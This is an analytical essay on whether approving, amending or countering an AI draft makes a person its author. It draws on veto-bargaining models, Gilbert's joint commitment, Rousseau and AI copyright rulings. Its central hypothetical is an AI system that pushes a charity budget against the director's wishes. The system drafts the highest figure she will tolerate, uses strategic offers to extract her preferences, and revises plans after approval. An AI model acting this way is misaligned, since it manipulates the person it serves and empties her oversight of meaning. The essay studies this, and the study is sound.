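# Approving an AI draft compared with amending or countering it: how much authorship each gives a human

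## What a person can do with an AI draft

In much work with artificial intelligence (AI), a language model drafts a letter, contract, budget, computer program or plan of action, and a person then approves the draft, changes it, counters it with her own or discards it. Her *response right* is what the rules or the software let her do with the draft. The narrowest right lets her only accept or refuse it. Wider ones let her alter its wording or substance before it takes effect. The question of whether a wider right makes the result more her own, and by how much, is older than AI. Legislatures set rules on who may amend a bill, courts decide who wrote a disputed work, and philosophers argue over what it takes for two people to have made something together.

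For example, a charity's director asks an AI system to draft next year's budget, which sets the share of the charity's free funds that goes to one programme, from 0 to 100 per cent. The director wants 50 per cent, but something in the system's training or instructions pushes the figure towards 90, whatever she would like. If she refuses the draft and nothing replaces it, last year's budget, which gave the programme 20 per cent, carries over.

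The *proposer* is whoever writes the draft, here the AI system. The *fallback* is what happens after a refusal, here the 20. The *last word* is the power to decide the final text once everyone has proposed changes.

How much a person can achieve by refusing an AI draft depends heavily on the fallback, meaning what happens if no draft is approved. In *Assessing the Power of the Purse* (2006), the political scientist Wehner compared the budget powers of 36 national legislatures on six measures, one of which was what happens if parliament has not approved the budget when the year begins. In some countries the government's own draft takes effect anyway. In others parliament votes interim money, last year's budget continues, or spending stops. Wehner reasoned that a legislature can extract concessions when the fallback is far from what the government wants, and that a government whose own draft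 is the fallback has no reason to offer any. A director whose accounting software will load the AI draft on 1 April unless somebody replaces it is in a similarly weak position, because her refusal alone won't stop the draft from taking effect.

### From yes or no to a blank page

*Accept-or-reject approval* lets the director say only yes or no to the draft as it stands. If the draft gives the programme 75, she can choose 75 or 20, but not the 50 she wants. Romer and Rosenthal (1978) modelled such take-it-or-leave-it offers in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*. In their *setter model*, a poor fallback lets the proposer win more than the voter would have chosen. Members of the US House of Representatives face nearly the same choice when a bill reaches the floor under a *closed rule*. The House Rules Committee's *Special Rule Types* defines a closed rule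 as one that effectively removes the opportunity to consider amendments, except those of the committee that reported the bill. An *open rule* admits any amendment that complies with the House's general rules. Structured and modified-open rules fall between the two. Structured rules admit only specified amendments, while modified-open rules require members to print their amendments in advance or cap the total time.

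The director gains something if the system gives her several drafts. OpenAI added this option to its coding agent Codex and invited people to "pick the best approach", according to an announcement that a user copied into the forum thread *Codex generates multiple responses simultaneously*. How much she gains depends on how widely the drafts vary. If she gets three budgets at 70, 80 and 90, all are above the 50 she wants, and the best she can do is 70. With a hundred and one budgets, one for each whole percentage, she could get 50 as surely as if she had typed it.

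*Striking* means deleting parts of the draft and leaving the rest unchanged. Suppose the draft's 90 consists of 45 for staff, 25 for a second site and 20 for publicity. The director can reach 65 by striking the second site, 70 by striking publicity, or 45 by striking both. She cannot reach 50, because the proposer set the size of each item. Presidents with a line-item veto have this power over budgets, though Wehner cites a count in which only two of 23 presidential systems, Argentina and the Philippines, had such a veto. Some legislatures may trim an item as well as delete it. A director with this "cuts only" power could bring the 90 down to 50, but she could not give the freed 40 to another programme, and if the draft had put the share at 30, she could not raise it.

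With a full *amendment right*, she can change the 90 to 50 and move the difference wherever she wants. Wehner graded legislatures on this scale too: zero for those that may only accept or reject, 3.3 for those that may only cut, 6.7 for those that may shift money within a fixed limit, and 10 for those with unrestricted powers. A legislature can have less power in practice than its formal grade suggests. In some parliamentary systems any change to the budget counts as a vote of no confidence, so members must either accept the government's figures or bring the government down. The OECD's *Best Practices for Parliaments in Budgeting* (2022) therefore places Westminster-style parliaments towards one end of the range, because they are almost unable to use the amendment powers they have. It places the US Congress, which can essentially rewrite the budget, at the other end.

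The director faces a more ordinary obstacle, *edit cost*, which is the time, effort and skill that a change takes. If forty other cells in a spreadsheet depend on the programme's share, changing it from 90 to 50 may take an afternoon, while approving the 90 takes a second.

*Recombining* uses only material that the proposer supplied. The director takes the programme's figure from one draft, the reserves policy from another and the staffing plan from a third. She may end up with a budget that no single draft contained, although she wrote none of its sentences.

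A *counterproposal* is a rival draft that the other side must answer. The director sends back a budget at 50 with her reasons, and the system replies with 65 and a note about staff contracts that the charity cannot end before the autumn. Unlike an edit, a counterproposal does not settle the figure until one side accepts the other's draft or makes the final decision. If that decision is the director's, she can stop arguing at any point and set the budget at 50, or move to 60 because she finds the point about the contracts convincing. If the system's second draft is final unless she refuses it, she can again only accept or refuse, and refusing means a budget of 20.

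She can also put the draft aside and write her own. She is then the proposer, limited by her time, her skill and any effect the 90 has already had on her sense of a normal figure.

### Whose text, whose decision

Someone who asks whose budget this is may be asking who chose its words and numbers, which is authorship of the text, or who decided that the charity will act on them, which is authorship of the decision. In *Forms of Talk*, the sociologist Goffman (1981) separated the two for speech, observing that people often speak words that are not their own. He called the person who selects the sentiments and words the *author*, the person who utters them the *animator*, and the person whose position they establish the *principal*. When a minister reads out a speechwriter's text, the speechwriter is the author and the minister is both animator and principal.

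A person can have either kind of authorship without the other. A director who approves 75 after hard thought may have made the decision without writing a word. A director who rewrites every paragraph for tone but never looks at the figure has written most of the text, but the figure, which determines how much money moves, still came from the system.

*Felt ownership* is a person's sense that the budget is hers, which researchers usually measure with questionnaires. She may feel much more ownership than her actual share of the authorship would justify, or less.

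Liability hardly depends on whether a person can only approve a draft or can also amend or counter it. In England and Wales, a charity's trustees are responsible for its decisions, including those they leave to a director. *Charities and artificial intelligence* (2024), a post from the Charity Commission, the regulator, says that trustees remain responsible when they use AI and must not delegate decision-making to it or base decisions on AI-generated content alone. They may breach their duties if they take a critical decision solely on AI advice without reasonable independent checks. The Commission's *Decision making for charity trustees* applies the same principle to advice from professionals, and adds that trustees who considered and acted on appropriate advice are likely to have some protection. Trustees are responsible for a budget whether they approve an AI draft unchanged or rewrite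 it line by line, so knowing who is liable does not settle who the author was.

### What current AI tools allow

AI tools differ in what they let a person do with a draft, largely because of choices their developers make. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) discuss agents, which are AI systems that carry out actions such as browsing the web or running code. They define an agent's autonomy as how far its designers meant it to operate without its user's involvement. They argue that developers can set autonomy separately from capability, so the same model with the same tools can consult its user at every turn or never. They define five levels of autonomy by the user's role.

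| Level and role | What the user can do | The director's position |
|---|---|---|
| 1, operator | Plans and directs the work; the agent helps on request | She writes the budget and asks for a figure or a check |
| 2, collaborator | Edits the agent's plan and output directly; can take over at any point | She types 50 over the 90 |
| 3, consultant | Comments and asks for changes, which the agent makes | She asks for 50 and waits for a new draft |
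| 4, approver | Signs off consequential steps and resolves blockages | She confirms or rejects the 90 |
| 5, observer | Reads the log; can switch the agent off | She finds the 90 in the log |

Both a collaborator and a consultant can object to the 90. The collaborator can type 50 into the budget herself, whereas the consultant can only request it, and the next draft may not contain it. An approver has less say than either, though slightly more than a yes or no. In Feng and colleagues' example, the agent picks a format for a report and asks the user to confirm it. If she rejects it, the agent offers other formats. The paper lists preventing approvers from rubber-stamping as an open problem.

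People find these roles hard to tell apart. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) tried them in a pilot questionnaire for software developers, who found the options difficult and slow to interpret, so the researchers switched to a simple scale from close supervision to independent work. Many products also span several levels. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applied the framework to 30 prominent agents and placed chat assistants at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at levels 4 to 5. On business platforms, staff configure an agent largely by hand, at level 1 or 2, but the deployed agent often runs at levels 3 to 5, triggered by an incoming email with nobody involved. Those staff have a lot of control over the agent's rules but may have none over a particular draft.

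Coding agents offer the most finely graded choices, because many can write a plan before they change any code. *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (2026) names Claude Code, VS Code and Cursor among the tools with a plan mode. The agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) lets its user approve the plan or send it back with feedback for another round. Users of the agent in xAI's *Plan Mode* can also comment on selected lines or quit the plan. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, Claude Code users can approve the plan, tell the agent what to change, or go further and rewrite the plan themselves in a text editor before the agent proceeds.

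Outside programming, Google's *Use Deep Research in Gemini Apps* describes a tool that drafts a research plan and shows two buttons, "Edit plan" and "Start research". Feng and colleagues class that product at level 3, where users request changes and the agent makes them, so the "Edit plan" label is poor evidence of who does the editing.

*AgentClick* (Zhuang, Xing and Zhang, 2026) criticizes agents in text terminals for presenting consequential actions as "binary prompts". The researchers built a browser page where the user can rewrite, reorder or delete the steps of a plan, approve individual blocks of a code change, or ask for a new version of one paragraph in an email. In one demonstration, the user asked for a lighter tone with emoji, and the agent used that style in its next email without being asked again, so amending one draft can also affect later ones.

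A person may be able to edit one part of an AI's work but only approve or reject another, even in the same session. For example, a developer can freely edit a coding agent's code but still face a yes-or-no prompt each time the agent tries to run a command. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers and found that 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code still often approved at least one type of action without close review. According to Anthropic, interactive sessions in recent versions of Claude Code start by default in a mode where a second model reviews actions in place of the user.

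Approval is not always final either. The agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* can call its planner again during a task, for instance after a failed test, and revise the plan the user approved. Unless the revision comes back to her for approval, she does not make the final decision. Wehner described a similar power in budgeting, where governments that may withhold or move money after the vote have "amendment authority in reverse". Some designs give the user a remedy. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined 22 agent systems in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* and found controls that let users interrupt the agent, take over a step from it, and specify in advance which actions need their approval.

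How much any of these controls adds to the director's claim to be the budget's author depends on what authorship is, and there are four main answers. The first is genuine approval, which makes her the author of a budget she did not write if she understands it, could have refused it and borne the consequences, and adopts it as hers. The second is power over the content, which makes the budget hers only as far as her wishes could have changed the figure. The third is contribution, which makes her the author only of what she put into the finished budget. The fourth is exchange, which makes the budget hers if it came from a process in which she and the proposer each had to respond to what the other put forward.

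## The view that a real yes or no is enough

On this view, a charity director who approves a budget drafted by an AI system is the author of the charity's decision if she could have refused it. A right to edit the draft would let her get a better budget without making it any more hers.

On this view, a draft has no effect until someone approves it. The system's 75 per cent does not move any of the charity's money, and the system could write a hundred such budgets without the charity having decided anything. The director's approval turns one of them into a decision. If she first changes the 75 to 50, the new version is also only a draft until she approves it. Her edit changes which budget she approves, but her approval still commits the charity.

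Everyday examples support this view. A woman who signs a will that her solicitor drafted has made her own will, even though she could not have written it herself. A couple who repeat the registrar's words are as married as a couple who wrote their own vows. If people authored only the decisions whose terms they composed, most mortgages and employment contracts would count as the decisions of the lawyers who drafted them.

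### Drafting a law and making it

Jean-Jacques Rousseau especially needed this argument because he wanted a people to live under laws of its own making but doubted that it could write them. In *The Legislator*, a chapter of *The Social Contract* (1762), he wrote that discovering the best rules for a nation would take a superior intelligence that understood every human passion without feeling any. He proposed that an exceptional outsider draft the laws but hold no power. He pointed out that most Greek towns asked foreigners to establish their laws, and that Lycurgus gave up his throne before giving laws to Sparta.

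Rousseau's main example was the decemvirs, the ten men whom Rome appointed in 451 BC to write down its laws. They told the people that no proposal of theirs could become law without the people's consent, and urged the Romans to be themselves authors of the laws that were to make them happy. Rousseau concluded that whoever draws up the laws should have no right to legislate, and that a people cannot give that right away even if it wants to. He argued that only the general will, what the citizens want as a body, can bind an individual. Nobody can be sure that a drafter's private will agrees with the general will until the people have voted freely, so a draft is not law before that vote.

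In the Roman historian Livy's fuller version of the story, the ten invited citizens to read the drafts, argue about them and report what each article had too much or too little of, and then corrected the text before the vote. Citizens could therefore do more than say yes or no, so the episode is weaker evidence for the view than Rousseau suggested.

A century before Rousseau, James Harrington gave the two jobs to separate assemblies in *The Commonwealth of Oceana* (1656), his plan for an English republic. A senate debates and proposes, and a second assembly, which represents the people, decides. He explained the design with two girls who share a cake, where one cuts and the other chooses. The chooser will take the larger piece, so the cutter does best by dividing the cake equally, and the chooser gets half without cutting it herself. Harrington reasoned that a single council that both divided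 and chose would keep the cake for itself.

This argument supports the chooser's power better than her authorship, and it depends on the proposer having a reason to make the alternative attractive, which most approvals lack. The girl with the knife makes both pieces, so if she cuts greedily, the other girl can take the larger one. The AI system writes only the draft and has no reason to make the alternative attractive. If the director refuses 75, she gets last year's 20, and a proposer can exploit a fallback that poor. Harrington also gave the people only part of the credit. He wrote that a law passes by the authority of the senate and the power of the people together, whereas Rousseau gave the drafter no share in making it.

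### Saying yes to somebody else's plan

Rousseau and Harrington were designing states, but the philosopher Gilbert (1993), in *Agreements, Coercion, and Obligation*, used a much smaller case. Mike suggests to Jane that he walk Fido at three and she feed him at five, and Jane says, "That's fine." Although Mike chose the tasks and times and Jane only agreed, Gilbert held that they had made what amounts to a joint decision.

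On Gilbert's account, Mike and Jane each openly express a willingness to accept the plan, and both know that both have done so. They then have a *joint commitment*, which binds them as a pair. Gilbert argued that this differs from an exchange of promises because the obligations of an agreement begin together and neither can exist without the other. If Mike promised to walk Fido and Jane then promised to feed him, Mike would have an obligation before Jane promised anything, and she would still have to keep her promise if he broke his. Gilbert compared a joint commitment to a string that two people hold taut, which goes slack if either lets go. Jane's two words therefore matter as much as Mike's whole proposal, because the commitment requires both of them.

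On this view, haggling adds nothing, because twenty rounds of counterproposals end in the same kind of commitment as one round. If Jane had answered "Make it four and six", she would have made Mike a new proposal, and the commitment would have begun when he said "fine" rather than when she did.

In *Shared intention and personal intentions*, Gilbert (2009) treated an equally short exchange as enough for two people to share an intention: "Shall we go to the library this afternoon?" and "Sure." She also argued that neither can then change or drop the plan alone, unless they have an understanding that allows it. An AI agent that rewrites a plan after its user has approved it breaks this rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* notes that some philosophers may find the rule too strict, since it stops anyone from withdrawing without permission. It also raises the worry that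 a participant who joins in mainly to manipulate the others may undermine the claim that they are acting together, which bears on a system whose instructions push the figure upwards.

Other accounts require even less than Gilbert's. In the philosopher Raimo Tuomela's "bulletin board" picture, somebody posts a plan on a public notice board and others join by signing up, with no separate agreement. Tuomela added that the participants jointly settle the content of their intention. People who find a finished notice, however, can settle it only by signing or not signing. The philosopher Rachar defends the view that two people can form a collective intention when one says "I'll go for a walk if you will" and the other answers "Well, then I will too." Critics object that such conditional intentions are not really intentions, or that they cannot explain what the walkers owe each other.

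*Goal-oriented Dialog as a Collaborative Subordinated Activity involving Collective Acceptance* (2008) uses a version of this idea as a rule for software that converses with people. A statement counts as collectively accepted by two agents once either has proposed it and the other has accepted it, regardless of who worded it or how many earlier versions they rejected.

These accounts explain how a yes makes a plan shared, but the question here is whether the director's yes makes the budget hers. Mike was willing to walk the dog, whereas an AI system may have no will of its own to express. If it has none, the director and the system cannot make a joint decision in Gilbert's sense. A defender of the view can welcome that result, because the director's will would be the only one involved and the decision would be hers alone. But the defender can then no longer use Gilbert's explanation of why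 assent is enough, and has to rely on the simpler point that nothing happens to the money until the director approves.

### Adopting what one did not make

Under the copyright theory of *authorship by adoption*, which sounds very like this view, a person becomes the author of something she did not plan by accepting it as hers. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (2025) traces the theory to *Alfred Bell & Co. v. Catalda Fine Arts*, a 1951 case about engravings of old paintings. The defendant argued that the engravings were copies, which copyright does not protect. The court found them different enough from the paintings, and remarked that even an accidental difference could count. If bad eyesight or a clap of thunder caused a copyist to make an unintended change, he could "adopt it as his and copyright it".

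The engraver in that remark had made the rest of the engraving himself and was adopting one slip, but people who claim copyright in AI output want adoption to cover the whole work. In comments to the U.S. Copyright Office, the Evangelical Christian Publishers Association compared a user who keeps prompting until she gets the output she wants with an artist who keeps dabbing paint on the canvas until the picture is right. The Authors Guild compared her with someone who keeps spinning a roulette wheel until it stops at a result they like.

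The U.S. Copyright Office sided with the Guild for reasons of control. Its staff gave Google's Gemini a long prompt for a picture of a cat in glasses and a robe, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday newspaper. The picture lacked the detailed wood specified in the prompt and included an unrequested human hand holding the newspaper. When they ran the same prompt again, they got a very different cat. The Office reasoned that a user who revises her prompt is "re-rolling" the dice, which gives her more pictures to choose from but no more control over how the system makes them. Chance alone does not disqualify an artist. Jackson Pollock could not dictate where every drop of paint would land, but he chose the colours and the number of layers and placed each addition with his own movements.

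The law professors Jane Ginsburg and Luke Ali Budiardjo had already rejected the theory in an article that the U.S. Copyright Office quotes. They argued that if people could become authors by adopting finished works they had no part in making, the law would name the wrong author and would in effect give adopters rights in ideas. Daniel Gervais, another law professor, imagined walking into a gallery of African savanna pictures with an idea already in mind, an elephant at sunset with trees in the distance. He might well find a picture that matched his idea, but that would not make him its author.

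Some authorities abroad give more weight to repeated choosing. In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court recognised a user as the author of an image he had made with more than 150 prompts and later adjustments. Japanese guidelines from 2024 list the user's selection among several outputs as one factor in deciding whether copyright applies.

A defender of the yes-or-no view can accept the American position in full, because copyright depends on who originated an expression, and the director claims only to have made a decision. The U.S. Copyright Office wrote that the final output reflects the user's acceptance of what the system produced, and acceptance is all the director needs to support her claim. Ginsburg and Budiardjo's worry about ideas does not apply either, since a director who approves 75 gains no right to stop other charities from choosing 75. Gervais did not paint the elephant, but if he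 buys the painting and hangs it in his hall, he has decided to display it there.

This reply works for a budget, whose purpose is to allocate money, but not for a text whose value depends on who wrote it. Suppose the director approves, unchanged, an AI-written letter of condolence to a volunteer's widow. Even if the director read it with great care before deciding to send it, the widow will think less of it if she learns that an AI wrote it.

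Even for the budget, the reply gives the director less than it seems to. Unlike Gervais, who wanted an elephant and got one, the director wanted 50 and got 75. She decided that 75 was better for the charity than 20, and she can defend that judgement to her trustees, but she never decided that the programme should have 75 rather than 50, because nobody offered her that choice. Her defender will answer that everyone chooses from what is available, and that a family who wanted a bigger kitchen still chose the house they bought. That is fair, but her claim to have chosen the budget then depends heavily on what else was available and how freely she could turn the draft down.

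### When a yes counts

For a yes or no to be real, a refusal has to stop the draft. Harrington applied this even to God in his reading of the Bible, where the Israelites had the power to confirm all their laws, including those that God proposed. When they asked for a king, they were in effect voting God out as their civil ruler, and God told Samuel to listen to them. Harrington wrote that there is no commonwealth where the people's vote has no effect. By the same reasoning, a language model's drafts presumably need human approval too.

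AI approvals usually fall short of this in more ordinary ways. People who plan things together sometimes wait for an explicit yes and sometimes let a proposal stand unless somebody objects. Among friends, "I'll book a table for eight" often needs no answer. The accounting software with the 1 April deadline also treats silence as approval. The director's silence is a decision only if she knew about the date, had time to read the draft and could have replaced it. A refusal can also fail if the system keeps making the same proposal. If it answers every no with another budget at 75 and she gives in at the ninth, her first eight refusals only delayed the result.

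The director also has to understand what she is approving. Gilbert described a woman, Betty, who has decided not to buy a house. A trickster covers up the contract so that she signs it believing she is giving him her autograph. Betty has signed the contract without deciding to buy the house. A director who approves a forty-page budget after reading only the summary has likewise decided on little more than the summary. Similarly, English courts will not uphold a will if the person who signed it did not know and approve its contents. That standard requires the signer to know what the document does, but not to be capable of drafting it.

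Rousseau's account of the lawgiver complicates his support for this view. He thought that ordinary people could not follow a wise lawgiver's reasoning, so founders of nations had to credit their laws to the gods, "persuading without convincing", as *The Legislator* puts it. People who vote for a text because they believe a god wrote it have barely used their right to refuse. To a lesser degree, the same is true of a director who approves 75 because the system is usually right about money.

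The hardest condition to state is that the fallback must be tolerable, and Gilbert's theory cannot supply it. Gilbert argued, against most philosophers, that an agreement made under coercion is a real agreement and creates obligations. If somebody holds a gun to Betty's head, she may sensibly decide to sign. When people say "he forced me to agree", the natural reading is that they did agree. A. John Simmons, one of the philosophers Gilbert was answering, held that people whose only alternative to the burdens of citizenship is emigration have not agreed to those burdens, whatever they say. If Gilbert is right, Betty has still made a decision at gunpoint, and anyone who wants to deny that the purchase is truly hers must add a separate requirement about her alternatives.

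The view requires only that the director could live with the result of refusing. If refusing produced the budget of 50 she wanted, it would do everything for her that an edit could, and the view would no longer be about a bare yes or no. If refusing meant that the charity couldn't pay its staff in April, we would learn almost nothing from her yes about what she thinks of 75. Last year's 20 falls between these. The programme would shrink, but everyone else would get paid, and she could live with it for a year, so the view counts the 75 as her decision. But if she minds 30 points too many as much as 30 too few, she would also have approved 55 or 79 over 20. On this view, she would be equally the author of any of these budgets, although the system alone picked the one she got.

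## The view that authorship is power over the content

Anyone troubled that the system alone picked the director's figure probably holds a different view of authorship, in which a budget is hers to the extent that she had power over its content. On this view, her approval matters only because her right to withhold it can change the figure. To find out how much power she had, one asks what the budget would have been if she had wanted something else.

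This view allows for degrees of authorship, whereas a bare yes does not. Political scientists have also spent decades working out how much a right of refusal is worth to its holder, and most of their results can be applied to the charity's budget with simple arithmetic.

### The most she will accept

Romer and Rosenthal considered school districts where officials propose a budget and residents vote on it. They pointed out that nobody competes with the officials, and that voters cannot insist on a better budget if only the officials may propose one. Economists had usually assumed that majority voting produces the spending level the median voter likes best, because rival candidates compete to offer it. In Romer and Rosenthal's model, the proposer, or setter, knows what the voters want, wants as much spending as possible and makes a single proposal. The law fixes what happens if the proposal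 fails. The setter need not be selfish, since a school superintendent, they wrote, may sincerely believe that the community needs more schooling than it would choose.

The director is the only voter. Call her ideal figure *h* (50) and the fallback *q* (20). Suppose the system aims for a final figure as close to 90 as possible, and the director minds a figure that is too high as much as one that is too low by the same amount.

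Refusing the draft leaves her with 20, which is 30 points from her ideal. She will therefore accept any draft within 30 points of 50, which means anything from 20 to 80. Cameron and McCarty (2004), in *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining*, give the general rule: when her ideal is above the fallback, she accepts anything from *q* to 2*h* − *q*. The system picks the figure in that range closest to 90, which is 80, and she approves it. (At exactly 80 she is indifferent, and the model counts a tie as a yes.)

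She is no happier with 80 than with last year's 20, so the system gets the whole benefit of replacing last year's budget. If the fallback were 40, she would accept only figures from 40 to 60, and the system would offer 60. If it were zero, she would accept anything up to 100, and the system could offer its target of 90. If she could amend the draft freely, she would set the figure at 50 in all these cases. The right to amend is worth 30 points to her when the fallback is 20, but only 10 when it is 40.

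Romer and Rosenthal concluded that a large majority of voters may be better off if the setter can impose some taxes without asking them, a result they called seemingly perverse. A district that is sure of some money has less to lose by refusing a bad proposal. Similarly, a rule that gave the programme 40 per cent without anyone's approval would take part of the decision away from the director but lower the final figure from 80 to 60. They made a related argument against zero-base budgeting, which makes agencies justify their whole budget afresh. If nobody wants an agency to close, the threat of a zero budget helps it get more money.

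The fallback may also have little to do with anyone now involved. Oregon law let school districts levy a certain sum without a vote, based on what the district had spent in 1916, with 6 per cent added for each year since. Romer and Rosenthal predicted that, other things equal, districts with a low 1916 base would end up with higher budgets in the 1970s. If power over the content is authorship, the people who set spending in 1916 share authorship of those later budgets, though some of them had probably died decades earlier.

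### Refusals that never happen

A system that did not anticipate the director's response would draft 90. Since 90 is 40 points from her ideal and 20 is only 30 points away, she would refuse, and the charity would keep last year's budget. A system that does anticipate her response drafts 80. Her right to refuse therefore lowers the figure by ten points even though she doesn't use it. If the fallback were 40, that right would lower the figure by thirty points.

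Cameron and McCarty point out that if Congress and the American president know each other's preferences, Congress never sends a bill that the president would veto, but the bills still move towards what the president wants. One therefore can't judge how powerful the veto is by counting vetoes. Records of AI approvals have the same limitation. A director who has approved two hundred drafts in a row may be approving them unread, or the system may be adjusting every draft to avoid what she would refuse. Telling these apart would require seeing what the system drafts for a director with different wishes.

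Shepsle and Weingast (1987), in *The Institutional Foundations of Committee Power*, describe committees of the US Congress that trim their bills to what the full chamber will pass. They treat this trimming as a sign of the chamber's influence and deny that it gives the committee any. By the same reasoning, the ten-point difference between 90 and 80 reflects the director's power.

However, the arithmetic shows that power over the content needs a careful definition. If the director wanted 45 instead of 50, she would accept figures from 20 to 70, and the system would draft 70. A five-point fall in her ideal would therefore lower the budget by ten points, compared with five if she could amend it freely. If power were measured by how far a change in her ideal moves the budget, a bare right of refusal would give her twice as much power as a right to amend. That is absurd, because refusal leaves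 the budget 25 or 30 points above what she wants. Changes in her ideal also have no effect at either end of the scale, since she gets 90 whenever it is 55 or more and 20 whenever it is 20 or less.

Authorship is better defined as the power to get the figure she wants, whatever it is. A free right to amend gives her this power completely, while a right to refuse gives her very little unless she can mislead the system. If it estimated that she wanted 35, it would predict that she would reject anything above 50, and it would draft exactly 50.

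### When editing takes work

Editing usually takes effort. The voters in Romer and Rosenthal's model could not edit at all, so what follows extends their model and is not one of their results. Let *c* be the effort of editing, measured in the same points as the budget. If *c* is 10, the director would rather accept a figure ten points from her ideal than change it.

She can now approve the draft, refuse it and end up 30 points from her ideal, or change it to 50, which is as bad for her as ending up 10 points away. She will approve anything within 10 points of 50, so the system drafts 60. In general it drafts *h* plus the smaller of *c* and the distance between *h* and *q*, but never goes above its target of 90. The table shows the final figure when the director wants 50.

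| Fallback | Yes or no only | Editing costs 30 | Editing costs 10 | Editing is free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 80 | 60 | 50 |
| 20 | 80 | 80 | 60 | 50 |
| 40 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 50 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

With a fallback of 20, the right to amend is worth nothing once the edit cost reaches 30, because editing is then no better for the director than refusing. With a fallback of 40, it is worth nothing once the edit cost reaches 10. A director with a better fallback gains less from the right to edit and stops using it at a lower edit cost.

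When the edit cost is 10, she approves the 60 unchanged, but the figure would have been 20 points higher if she had no right to change it. Whoever controls the edit cost therefore has some control over the budget. A software designer who locks cells, hides formulas or spreads the programme's share across forty linked entries pushes the figure from 50 towards 80, even if the designer never thinks about the charity.

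The kind of effort a correction takes matters as well as the amount. Suppose the effort depends only on the size of the change, at half a point of trouble for every point she moves the figure. Correcting a 60 to 50 would then take 5 points of trouble, while leaving it would be as bad for her as 10. She would correct it, along with any other draft above 50, so the system would gain nothing by drafting high. Its advantage comes from the fixed part of the effort, such as the afternoon she would need to learn how the spreadsheet works before changing anything.

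The director can save some work by asking the system to make the change, but she may then lose control of the final draft.

### Who writes the final draft

Suppose the director changes the 90 to 50, and the system adjusts the rest of the budget to fit and returns a version that she can only accept or refuse. If refusal still means last year's 20, the system can return a budget with 80, and she will approve it for the same reason as before, so her edit has gained her nothing. If refusal instead leaves her own version in force, she falls back to 50 and will refuse anything higher. She therefore needs to know what happens if she rejects the last version, as well as whether she may edit the first.

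Shepsle and Weingast used this point to explain why congressional committees seemed to control policy in their fields even though other members could amend their bills. They argued that the committees' power came from what happened after the amendments. The House and Senate have to pass identical texts, and for most major bills in that period a conference committee settled the differences. Its members came almost entirely from the committees that had written the bill. On ordinary legislation between 1981 and 1983, outsiders made up less than 1 per cent of the House's negotiators and about 1 per cent of the Senate's. Each chamber then had to accept or reject the negotiated text without amending it.

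This procedure gave committees two powers, which would affect the director very differently. The first is a late veto, the power to kill a bill after others have amended it. If the system could only cancel her amended budget and restore last year's 20, it would leave her 50 alone, because 50 is closer to 90 than 20 is. It would use the veto only if she cut the programme below 20, say to 10. The second is the power to rewrite the text within the limits of what the voters will accept, with which the system can turn her 50 into 80.

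A late veto can discourage people from proposing amendments that they and most of their colleagues want. In Shepsle and Weingast's example, two of three legislators prefer an amended bill to the committee's version, but the committee would rather have no bill than the amended one. One of the two also prefers the committee's version to no bill, so she votes against the amendment, though she likes it. Observers tend to describe such votes as deference to the committee's expertise. A director could look just as deferential if she stopped correcting the programme's share because the system's final pass always undoes her correction.

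The political scientist Keith Krehbiel disputed this account of Congress in *Why are Congressional Committees Powerful?* (1987), an exchange with Shepsle and Weingast. He argued that committees had never held a late veto that their chambers could not get around. Shepsle and Weingast had themselves noted that as many as three-quarters of public laws avoided a conference, and that a chamber could send a negotiated text back, although they thought that this often killed the bill. By the same reasoning, if the charity's director can open the accounting software and type 50 herself after the system's final pass, she has the last word, however many times the system redrafts.

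### Refusing more than once

A director who cannot edit can still refuse the 80 and ask for another draft, but this does not help her if the system already knows what she wants. *Rethinking Political Bargaining* (Primo 2002) models a single proposer who can make any number of offers and finds the same outcome as with one offer, however impatient either side is.

Cameron and McCarty explain why by working backwards from the last round. In that round the system offers 80, and she accepts because 80 is no worse for her than 20. If she refuses in the round before, she gets 20 for now and 80 later, which is no better for her than accepting 80 at once. She therefore accepts in that round too, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. She can threaten to refuse everything above 50, but the threat is not credible because she would give in at the end. A resolution by her trustees forbidding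 any share above 55 would be more effective because it would prevent her from giving in.

Refusal becomes more useful when the system does not know her ideal, because each refusal is then evidence about it. In *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, Ali, Kartik and Kleiner (2023) studied a proposer who can make offers indefinitely but cannot commit to future ones, and found that such bargaining can follow two very different patterns.

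In one, the system proposes a high figure first and lowers it after each refusal. A director who wants 50 can wait until the drafts come down to about 50. If she loses little by waiting, and the system's estimate leaves some chance that she wants no more than last year's 20, she ends up almost as well off as if she could edit. Economists know this reasoning from the Coase conjecture about a monopolist selling durable goods. Customers who expect the price to fall will wait, so the monopolist competes with its own later prices.

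The other pattern, which the three economists call leapfrogging, starts with a low offer. In their simplest example, adapted to the charity's figures, the system knows that the director wants either 50 or 60 and thinks 60 much more likely. It first drafts slightly less than 30. A director who wants 50 accepts, since this is better than 20 and she expects only 90 if she refuses. A director who wants 60 refuses, because 90 is slightly closer to her ideal. The refusal shows that she wants 60, so the system drafts 90 and never comes down, and she accepts because 20 would be worse. Without the low first offer, the system would have had to settle for 80 from either director. The low offer is worth making only if the system considers 60 more than five times as likely as 50.

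Under the same general conditions, both patterns can be equilibria, meaning that neither side would gain by acting differently. The theory does not predict which will occur, and Ali, Kartik and Kleiner suggest that it depends on the norms of the setting. A director who wants a budget of 50 and can refuse as many times as she likes might therefore get almost exactly 50, or about 30.

Even one chance to propose again can help the proposer. Evdokimov (2022), in *The Coase Conjecture and Agreement Rules in Policy Bargaining*, uses the example of New York State, which holds about 750 school budget votes a year. If voters reject a budget, officials can revise it and hold one more vote. If voters reject the revised budget too, a contingency budget with no increase in spending takes effect. From 2015 to 2019, voters rejected 0.7 to 2.4 per cent of first proposals and 16.7 to 33.3 per cent of revised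 ones.

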